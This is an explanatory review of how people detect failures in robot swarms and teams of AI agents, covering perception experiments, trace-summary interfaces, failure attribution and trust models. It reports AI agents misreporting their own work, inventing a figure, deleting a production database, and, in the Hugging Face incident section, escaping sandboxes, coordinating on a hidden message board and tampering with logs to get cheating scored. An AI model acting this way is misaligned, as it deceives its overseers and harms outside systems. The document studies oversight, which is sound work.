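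Once she has noticed some stragglers, she has to judge how many there are. People can take in up to about four objects at a glance, as *Grouping strategies in numerosity perception between intrinsic and extrinsic grouping cues* describes. Beyond that they have to count, which takes longer with every object. When there are too many to count in the time available, they estimate, and their typical error grows in proportion to the number of objects (*Weber's law*). Ten stragglers are too many to take in at a glance, and they may rejoin the flock or drift off the screen while she counts. Stragglers also seldom lie in a regular arrangement, which makes them harder to count. *The complexity of simple counting* cites earlier experiments in which people got the exact count more often when the objects were regularly arranged.

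A share is harder to estimate than a number because it depends on two numbers. Suppose the operator's estimates are typically 20% off, both for the stragglers and for the whole swarm, and the two errors are independent. Her error in the share is then about 28% of its true value, the square root of 0.2² + 0.2². A true share of 5% would typically come out between 3.6% and 6.4%, and a true share of 50% between 36% and 64%. She could tell 5% from 10% fairly reliably but hardly 50% from 55%. If she knows that the swarm has exactly 200 drones, only the error in the number of stragglers remains, and the range for a true 50% narrows to between 40% and 60%.

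Stragglers tend to clump, but this may matter less than one would expect, at least when there are few of them. In an experiment reported in *Groupitizing*, people briefly saw 5 to 15 items and estimated how many there were. Dividing the items into small groups did not significantly change the average estimate.

An operator who counted every straggler correctly still would not know how many robots were faulty, because a swarm with many stragglers might have only a handful of faulty robots, or none. Shefi (2025) points out that a small proportion of robots that cannot keep up can completely disrupt the order of a swarm, especially if the robots steer mainly by sight and cannot tell a slow neighbour from their own movement. Order can also suffer when every robot works normally, because robots that rely on sight misjudge distances and block one another's view.

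### Judging degradation in 21 short clips

Capiola and colleagues showed each online participant 21 simulations, in random order, of a swarm flocking by consensus. Each simulation lasted 30 seconds, and the share of robots that degraded varied between simulations. Participants had to respond if they noticed degradation, estimate its extent and state how confident they were in the estimate. They also described their strategies in their own words, and many had used similar ones.

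The share of degraded robots affected whether people detected the problem, how accurate their estimates were and how confident they felt. But the researchers had expected a linear effect, and they did not find one. A linear effect would mean that each further step in degradation changed the average answer by about the same amount in the same direction. Two invented sets of results show how degradation can matter without having such an effect:

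| Share of robots degraded | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who notice, steady rise | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Viewers who notice, rise and fall | 40% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

In the rise-and-fall pattern, the level of degradation makes a large difference, but the best straight line through the four figures is flat. The best straight line through a curve that rises quickly and then levels off would still slope upwards. So either people's performance and confidence went down as well as up as degradation increased, or any steady trend was too weak to stand out from the differences between people and between clips.

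Detection could plausibly become worse at high levels of degradation, because an observer finds stragglers by comparing them with the flock, and little of the flock remains once most robots have broken away. O'Keeffe's software had the same difficulty once six or more of its ten robots were worn. This is only a possible explanation, and weak trends alone may account for the result.

The difference matters for correcting operators' estimates. If operators always reported half the true share of faulty robots, a designer could tell them to double their estimates. But if their reports rise and then fall as more robots fail, the same report could come from a mildly or a badly degraded swarm, and no rule of that kind would work.

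Degradation affected both confidence and accuracy, but this does not mean that people were more confident when they were right. Someone might feel most confident about a badly degraded swarm, because it is obviously in disarray, yet be furthest from the true share, as Weber's law would predict. To measure how well calibrated people were, one would have to compare their confidence with their accuracy on each answer.

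The mix of clips also limits what the experiment can show about false alarms. Capiola and colleagues mention one trial with no degradation, and they excluded 398 cases from it from one calculation because not responding was the correct answer there. If that was the only one of the 21 clips without degradation, a participant who reported degradation every time would have been right in 95% of them. Each participant's false-alarm rate could only be 0% or 100%, so the researchers could not calculate a meaningful d' for any individual. They could still pool the answers of many participants, but a pooled figure would not separate people who detect degradation well from people who report it readily.

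Two years later, Capiola and a partly different team repeated the experiment in *Detecting Swarm Degradation* and again found that people were not competent at detecting degradation or estimating its extent. Swarm size is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Pang and Liu's volunteers had only six drones to watch and about four in ten still did not locate the fault.

The 2021 results left open whether the dots contained enough information for anyone to do better. The 2023 experiment addressed this with a cluster analysis of the simulations, in which software grouped the dots by how close together they were, much as a person does by eye, but using exact positions. The clusters correlated with how reliable the swarm was. The positions therefore did carry information about degradation, and people performed poorly at least partly because they failed to extract it.

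To use this correlation as an alarm, an operator would need to know the alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate. A healthy flock that splits around an obstacle forms two clusters, as a failing one might. The researchers want further work to make the analysis suitable for real-time use. The comparison with people also somewhat favours the software, because the experiment counted robots as degraded only if they broke from the swarm's consensus, and such robots tend to end up in separate clusters.

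### Telling faulty robots from malicious ones

An operator who correctly detects a problem may still have to find its cause. If some robots are broken, she can recall them for repair. If an attacker has taken control of them, she may have to cut them off at once and distrust everything they have reported. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues (2023) asked participants to monitor an idealized simulation of a search-and-rescue task, detect degraded behaviour, and classify it as the work of faulty or malicious robots. Participants found both detection and classification challenging, and their accuracy depended on the kind of degradation. The researchers expect the results to vary strongly with the setting.

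Attribution should be harder than detection, because evidence that something is wrong often reveals little about the cause. Suppose a robot stands still in a corridor for a minute, and that 5% of sound robots, 60% of faulty ones and 40% of malicious ones do this. A faulty robot is 12 times as likely as a sound one to stand still, so the sighting is strong evidence of trouble. But a faulty robot is only 1.5 times as likely as a malicious one to do so. If something is wrong, an operator who had thought the two causes equally probable should now put the chance of a fault at only 60%. Whoever controls a malicious robot also has good reason to make it behave like a faulty one, which would bring the ratio of 1.5 closer to 1.

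The errors also compound, so an operator who detects 70% of degraded swarms and correctly identifies the cause in 70% of those gets both judgements right for 49% of all degraded swarms. If she chose the cause by coin toss, she would get both right for 35%.

Even without an attacker, it can be hard to tell which robot is faulty. *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection* (Cui, 2026) describes how one malfunctioning robot can impair its neighbours, which may then impair others. A healthy robot stuck behind a broken one also makes no progress, so the two can look the same on a map of moving dots. An operator who removes the healthy robot loses a working robot and still has the fault.

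In Bullock and colleagues' study, participants who interacted more with the swarm, by giving it commands and watching how it responded, were not significantly more accurate. Interaction may still help. Participants chose how much to interact, and those who were struggling may have given more commands because they were unsure, which would have hidden any benefit.

More interaction also won't necessarily help. A command is informative only if sound and faulty robots respond to it differently. An order to turn will expose a drone with a jammed rudder, but not one with a smeared lens, and a malicious robot may obey it perfectly. Commands also disturb the swarm. Even a sound swarm looks disordered while its robots settle on a new heading, so an operator who gives one command after another keeps causing the disorder she is trying to interpret. One well-chosen command followed by a pause might reveal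 more than ten in quick succession, a difference that a count of interactions would not show.

An experiment on awareness similarly suggests that people can get better at steering a swarm without becoming more aware of what is happening in it. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots reach a target. They could push robots along by swiping and mark hazardous areas that would disable any robot entering them. The researchers occasionally paused the task to ask about the current situation, including the loss of robots. Over repeated attempts, people got the robots closer to the target, but their awareness of the situation stayed about the same, even though people with better awareness tended to perform better.

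### From short clips to long missions

Most of the people in these experiments had little or no experience with robot swarms. A trained operator would know how her swarm normally looks after a turn or in a strong wind, unlike a stranger watching a 30-second clip. She would also watch it for hours, so she could compare its current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Bullock and colleagues think that operators will generally need specific training. The performance of novices therefore does not establish the best that people can do.

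The experiments were easier than the job in other respects. Participants knew they were looking for degradation and had to stay attentive only for a series of short clips. Seiffert and colleagues expect supervisors to oversee swarms for eight hours or more, sometimes for days, while handling other duties. Under those conditions, an operator may miss a straggler because she is looking at something else.

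Faults were also far more common in the clips than they would be in service. Suppose an operator flags 60% of degraded swarms and 20% of sound ones. If she watches 20 degraded swarms and one sound one, about 98% of her warnings will be correct. If only 5% of swarms are degraded, about 14% of her warnings will be correct, even though she is just as good at telling the two apart. After enough needless recalls, she might become slower to flag swarms and so miss more real faults.

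Finally, experiments on detecting degradation usually show every robot, but a real display may not be able to, because, as Walker notes, limited communication may prevent a large swarm from reporting every position as it changes. In another of his experiments, 26 people watched 256 robots and drew the area they expected the swarm to occupy at the end of a 30-second trial. He scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true area by the total area the two covered. The average score was 50.5% when people saw every robot and 51.2% when they saw only an ellipse outlining the swarm, a second ellipse marking its middle half and a cross at its centre.

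The individual dots, then, did not help people predict where the swarm would go. Seiffert and colleagues likewise suggest replacing the dots with a single picture of the overall motion, since people perceive that anyway. But a drone that falls far behind would only stretch the outer ellipse, and one that fails in the middle of the flock might not change the picture at all.

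## Judging AI software agents from their logs and results

Someone who supervises a team of AI software agents usually has much more information than the operator of a drone swarm, who sees little except moving dots. These agents are programs built on large language models, which generate text, and they leave a written record as they work. The supervisor may be able to read their plan, the messages they send one another, a log of every search and file edit, and the finished product, such as a report or a piece of code.

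More evidence does not necessarily make the judgement easier. A dot's position measures what a drone is doing, but an agent's message is its own description of what it has done, which can be wrong. A log can also run to hundreds of steps, far more than most people will read for a task they delegated to save time.

### A wrong price in a plausible report

Suppose a town will buy new street lamps only if they would pay for themselves within six years. Its energy manager asks three agents to work out how long that would take. A planner divides up the work, a researcher collects the figures and does the calculation, and a checker reviews the result.

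The 1,200 new lamps would cost £420,000 and save 288,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The planner tells the researcher to take the electricity price from the town's supply contract. The researcher tries to open the contract but fails. It then writes that the contract price is £0.30 per kilowatt-hour, a typical retail price, when the actual contract price is £0.18.

Reported payback: 420,000 ÷ (288,000 × 0.30) = 4.9 years

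True payback: 420,000 ÷ (288,000 × 0.18) = 8.1 years

The checker receives the researcher's figures but not the contract. It repeats the arithmetic, finds no mistake and writes that it has verified the calculation. The manager receives a tidy report that recommends buying the lamps.

| Record | Relevant content | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | Payback of 4.9 years, with the contract named as the source of the price | No |
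| Plan | An instruction to take the price from the contract | No |
| Messages between agents | A price of £0.30, followed by the checker's approval | No |
| Log of actions | A failed attempt to open the contract and no successful one | Yes, if somebody reads that entry |
| The contract itself | A price of £0.18 | Yes |

The log of actions helps here because the software that runs the agents' actions writes it, not the agents themselves. The checker's approval is no evidence that the researcher's price is right, because the checker would have approved the arithmetic at either price. As with the green map, a sound process and a faulty one can produce the same visible result.

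Users often report failures like the researcher's. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent did a task in a way its user had not expected. They found 6,623 cases and sorted them into 23 categories. In 679 cases, about 10%, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user described an agent that claimed to have updated 15 files but had left one unchanged.

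Sometimes nobody outside the development team can get the log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), which a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. An operator may have better access to her own system, but she should find out which records it keeps before she needs them.

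### Finding errors in an agent's trace

If the log contains the answer, presenting it better should help people find it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites, runs code and edits files. Magentic-UI shows its user a *trace*, a step-by-step account of its actions with explanations and screenshots. Participants worked with it as a single agent, although in the first study they ran three tasks at once.

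In that first, exploratory study, twelve employees of a large technology company asked the agent to put a pizza in an online basket, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Although they could watch, correct and redirect the agent, the final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the appetizer task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

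In the most common aquarium error, which resembled the wrong electricity price, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the trace, which listed three added items, although the basket in the browser held only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge finished answers:

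| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each percentage for wrong answers rests on only 23 judgements, and the flowchart and the specification differ by six. Each summary also came with its own tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The process would look reasonable in the street-lamp case too, because reading the contract, calculating the savings and checking the result are the right steps, even though the agents carried out one of them wrongly.

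For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with one close to the original. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and the tasks paired with each, so neither should have favoured one interface.

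The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
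| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 out of 24, so the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

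The new interface did change how well participants' confidence indicated whether an answer was right. With the original interface, their average confidence in the answers they accepted was 5.05 when the answer was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so a low rating was a useful warning. With the new one, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so a low rating no longer signaled an error. This comparison rests on 11 accepted errors per interface. Most of the intervals in the table include no effect, and the one for confidence in accepted errors only just excludes zero.

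The researchers suggest that the ticks may be one cause. They wrote the summaries by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was mistaken, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. A similar summary of the street-lamp report would have shown a green tick beside "price taken from the supply contract". Participants could also browse freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the interfaces.

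### Confidence in code with hidden defects

A test can show whether a short program meets its requirements, while people can disagree about whether an answer is good enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used such programs to study silent failures. Each of 36 participants supervised one coding agent through six short Python programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect.

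The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the code met every requirement.

| Task | Hidden defect | Defects corrected | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
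| List who attended each class | Drops people from every class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the file instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
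| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Participants corrected 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not correct the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. The share of defects corrected varied ninefold between tasks, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50.

People who handed over faulty code were almost as confident as those who had found and fixed a defect. Average confidence was 4.30 for corrected code and 4.12 for faulty code in the first three tasks, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the last three. An employer could hardly have used confidence to pick out the faulty programs.

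Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as reading the code or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect. For the 71 hidden defects, the researchers traced how far people got:

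- In 65 cases they did at least one check beyond the required one.
- In 40 they checked for a risk specific to the task.
- In 35 they produced evidence that revealed the defect.
- In 30 they recognized it.
- In 26 they fixed it. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

Nearly everyone checked something, but many checks could not have revealed the defect. In 23 cases people ran only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. For the billing task, a useful test would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund and check that the total was zero. Testing a cancelled charge would not have helped, because the code handled cancellations correctly. In five cases people produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize what it meant.

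Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence, at least when comparing one person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated the thoroughness of their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. But a person who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

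People with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Feedback may have helped people check but did not improve their confidence ratings. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Seeing the agent fail visibly may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a correct program came in between, though the second figure comes from only six people.

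### Naming the responsible agent and step

The coding experiment had only one agent, so it was clear which agent to blame. The energy manager who discovers that the lamps will take eight years to pay for themselves has to work out which of three agents caused the error. *Failure attribution* is the task of naming the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive error.

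*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reports that this often takes people considerable effort, and tests whether a language model can do it for them. The model read the log of a failed run in one of three ways:

1. It read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step.
2. It read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged mistaken.
3. It decided which half of the log contained the error, then divided that half again, until one step remained.

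The last two methods split the problem into many small judgments, and each one adds a chance of error. Suppose the decisive error is at step 20 and the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. If it reads step by step and stops at the first step it flags, it has only a 38% chance of reaching step 20. Finding one step in a log of 64 by repeated halving takes six decisions, and if each is right 90% of the time, all six are right 53% of the time.

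Papers also define the decisive error differently. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines it as the earliest critical error that causes the failure, which in the street-lamp run is the researcher's invented price. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) defines it as the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. Under this definition, the decisive error may be the checker's approval, because the checker could still have asked for the contract. The manager might also reasonably blame the planner for not giving the checker the contract.

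A counterfactual test checks whether the run would have succeeded if a given step had been right. *DCFA* (2026) uses a version of it to select candidate errors. The test rules out harmless mistakes, such as a misspelt heading, but it leaves both the researcher's wrong price and the checker's approval as candidates, because the report would have been right if either agent had done its job properly.

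The data for testing these methods has grown quickly. The original collection, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from hand-built teams. *ReCast* (2026) describes its successor, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326. To build it, researchers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. They therefore know which step caused each failure without relying on someone's reading of the log.

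Natural failures may be messier. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that a run can contain other poor steps besides the one marked as decisive, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some runs in the new collection have more than one acceptable answer. *DeFA* also counts how often a method comes within one or three steps of the correct step. This may be the more useful score for an operator, because an answer within three steps leaves only seven entries of a long log to check. Accuracy at finding the agent is hard to compare with accuracy at finding the step, because in a log with four equally active agents and 50 steps, random guessing finds the agent 25% of the time and the step 2% of the time.

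Results for single agents may be a poor guide to groups. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves single-agent runs out of its test because existing methods already identify the causes of failures in those runs almost perfectly.

An operator also has less information than some of these methods receive. The original tests could supply the correct answer to the task, which an operator relying on the agents to find it would not have. *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution without the correct answer, which is closer to the manager's position. But it uses only runs already known to have failed, so it does not show how often a method would attribute a fault to an agent in a sound run. The manager has no reason to ask who is responsible for the 4.9-year figure until he suspects it is wrong.

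### What users can see when an agent fails

It is hard to establish how often people fail to suspect a problem, because unnoticed failures go unreported. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly documented incidents, including failures of ordinary chatbots as well as of agents that act independently. It sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. In 152 incidents an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. In 38, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next.

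Errors in a finished document can be hard to spot. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm identified them after publication. In another incident, an agent on the app-building service Lovable wrote a login check that admitted unauthorized users and blocked authorized ones. This fault had a common cause and went out in more than 170 apps.

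Operators may see a failure too late to stop it. Wang and colleagues found that people saw the failure but had no chance to stop it in six of the 453 incidents in which they took part in each step, and in 54 of the 242 in which the agent worked largely on its own. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The researchers caution that these counts cover only what is in the public record and don't measure how often each failure happens. They attribute much of what users can see and stop to how the agent is set up, such as whether it must ask for approval before a consequential step.

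Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate how serious failures were and how easy they would be to notice. Each user read short descriptions of five of the 23 categories of failure. Users tended to expect the more serious categories to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The categories they rated as both serious and hard to notice included agents bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without asking and misreporting their own actions.

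These ratings are opinions about how easy failures are to notice and do not measure detection. Each category also had only 14 to 17 raters. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. We would expect this difference even if they learned nothing from the experience, because people who missed a failure will say they never had it, which leaves only those who noticed it in the experienced group.

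### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the agents in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) with controls that should have isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

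The agents also communicated with one another. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. According to the summary in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, they found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who treated these agents as 1,200 separate tests would have misjudged the evidence, because hundreds of agents could act on what one had learned.

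Operators can use a log of actions to expose a false account only if the agents cannot alter the log. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the test's scoring program accept cheating.

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI on the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so their findings are much less informative about how the problem developed before then.

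The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. So there was evidence that the agents were not isolated, but OpenAI did not draw the right conclusion from it in time.

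OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack with its own agents. Its technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery to 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July and first disclosed the agents' message board in a conference talk on 5 August.

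## How trust in a group changes as members fail

An operator who supervises the same drones every week sees both good and bad surveys, and her trust changes as they accumulate. Researchers often miss this change because they measure trust only once, at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view and propose a model of how trust changes from one task to the next that is simple enough to work through by hand.

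### A running score of successes and failures

The model keeps two totals, α for successes and β for failures, and computes trust as

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts differ from person to person, and so do the starting values of α and β, which represent a person's attitude before the first task. Trust lies between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). α and β define a Beta distribution, a curve over 0 to 1 whose average is the trust value and which narrows as α and β grow.

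Suppose the drone operator starts with α = 9 and β = 1, so her trust is 0.90. A failed survey adds 2 to β, and a successful one adds 0.5 to α. After one failure, her trust is 9/12, or 0.75. If every later survey succeeds, it recovers as follows:

| Successes since the failure | 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 9 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| β | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trust | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

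Recovery takes 36 successes partly because a failure counts four times as much as a success, but the high starting trust matters more. Trust is 0.90 when α is nine times β, so each unit that a failure adds to β requires nine more units of α. Even if failures and successes had equal weights, the operator would need nine successes to make up for one failure.

People can therefore react more to failures than to successes even if they give both the same weight. With both weights set to 1, a failure would lower the operator's trust from 0.90 to 0.82, while a success would raise it only to 0.91, because the operator already expected success. To find out whether failures count for more, researchers have to estimate the two weights for each person.

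The model also predicts where trust will settle. If the drones succeed in a constant share r of their surveys, the operator's trust approaches

(r × 0.5) / (r × 0.5 + (1 − r) × 2)

For drones that succeed 90% of the time, her trust is 0.69. To keep it at 0.90, they would have to succeed 36 times for every failure, or in 97.3% of surveys. A trust rating is not a probability of success, so the gap between 0.69 and 90% does not prove that she trusts the drones too little.

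### Evidence that failures count for more

Guo and Yang estimated the weights from existing data on 39 people. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones issued alerts when they detected a threat, with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants completed 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. For most participants, a failure had a larger estimated weight than a success.

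A failure in this experiment was a missed threat or a false alarm, and no drone broke down. Participants were therefore dealing with an unreliable detector, not a group that was losing members. The weights may differ when people can see that part of a group has stopped working.

To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust ratings after fitting the model to the other 38 people and to that person's first ten ratings. They also gave the model a new rating from the person every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Guo and Yang had simplified both older models to use only the drones' performance, so the comparison does not show how well the full versions would have done. When the new model received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085, so the trust of an operator who is too busy to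 rate it would be harder to predict.

Some people did not fit the model. Guo and Yang describe "oscillators", whose trust swung much more than the drones' record would explain, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four participants reported almost no trust from beginning to end. An average over all participants would describe neither type well.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, found similar variety with a robot formation. Their 51 participants supervised a ring of simulated robots that searched a 50-by-50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. Participants set the ring's width with a slider, and a wider ring moved faster but was less likely to confirm a survivor. They also did subtractions as a second task and reported every rise or fall in their trust.

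The researchers fitted one set of trust coefficients for periods when the formation's recent rate of finding survivors was below its longer-term rate, and another for periods when it was above. About a third of participants lost trust faster than they gained it, about 8% did the opposite, and the remaining 59% gained and lost trust at similar speeds. This seems to contradict Guo and Yang's finding that most people give failures more weight.

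The contradiction is smaller than it looks because Williams and colleagues sorted people by how quickly their trust changed, not by how strongly it reacted to performance. People in the largest cluster also reacted more strongly when the formation did worse than expected (a coefficient of 24.2) than when it did better (8.9). The "pessimistic" third had negative coefficients in both cases, which, taken literally, would mean that their trust fell when performance improved. Something other than the rate of finding survivors probably influenced their ratings.

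*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of people's trust in robots after a temporary failure. In its experiment, 22 people each searched a large room for imaginary gas leaks with two real wheeled robots. Participants could inspect some of the pipes alone but had to call a robot to help with others. For half of the participants, a message warned of a possible communications problem, and both robots then stopped answering calls for three minutes before becoming responsive again.

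After the search, people who had experienced the interruption trusted the robots significantly less than people who had not. They also rated the robots lower on integrity and on acting as part of the team, although the message had attributed the interruption to the radio link. The experiment cannot show how long trust would take to recover, because the researchers measured it only before and after the search. It was also limited because two experimenters controlled the robots remotely and no participant experienced more than one interruption.

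### What the running score leaves out

The model assumes that the agents' reliability stays constant, as Guo and Yang acknowledge. This is a serious limitation for an operator whose drones are wearing out. Suppose she has α = 9 and β = 1, while a more experienced colleague has α = 90 and β = 10. Both have a trust of 0.90. If every later survey fails, her trust falls to 0.50 after four failures, but her colleague's takes 40 failures to fall that far. A long record makes trust more stable in the model, which is sensible while the drones stay the same but makes the colleague very slow to respond once they change.

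After five failures in a row, a real colleague would presumably suspect that the old record no longer applied and give it less weight, rather than wait for 40 failures. The model cannot do this because it gives a failure from last year the same weight as one from yesterday.

Silent failures can raise the operator's trust. If drone 14's lens is smeared but the map turns green every time, she records every survey as a success. After 20 surveys, her α has grown from 9 to 19 and her trust from 0.90 to 0.95. Then she opens the photographs and discovers that the client cannot use any of the 20 surveys. If she counts this as one failure, her trust falls to 0.86. If she recounts all 20 surveys as failures, it falls to 0.18. The model has no rule for revising old entries, and researchers do not seem to have tested which reaction is closer to what people do.

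Guo and Yang also note that they model every result as a success or a failure and assume that the person sees it immediately. Many groups achieve only part of a goal, and an operator may not learn how much until later. The model also leaves out the condition of individual members. In the earlier example of 20 drones with five to spare, a survey failed about once in 3,000 missions, so the operator's trust would settle above 0.99 even though most missions included at least one faulty drone. The operator could reasonably trust the survey to succeed, but that trust would be a poor guide to whether the drones needed repair.

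*TIP* (2023) describes research on trust models for teams with several people and several robots as extremely limited. It draws ideas from reputation systems, which let a buyer assess a seller from other buyers' experience.

### Three experiments with degraded swarms

An operator has to decide whether a mission succeeded before she can add to α or β. This can be difficult when a swarm loses robots, because she may see a broken formation but a good result. Three experiments by overlapping groups of researchers tested how such losses affect people's trust, and their results appear to conflict.

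In the first study, published in 2020, people watched recordings of swarms that searched for targets while some of the robots degraded. They were more willing to rely on swarms with 5% or 15% of their robots degraded than on swarms with 20% or 50%. But Hamdan and colleagues point out that the viewers could not control the swarm and that its success did not affect their pay. The viewers therefore had no real reason to feel vulnerable, and most definitions of trust require vulnerability.

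Everyone also watched the same six recordings, one for each level of degradation. If the recording with 50% degradation happened to include an awkward turn near an obstacle, viewers might have rated that swarm lower because of the turn. The experiment could not separate the effects of such chance events from the effect of losing robots.

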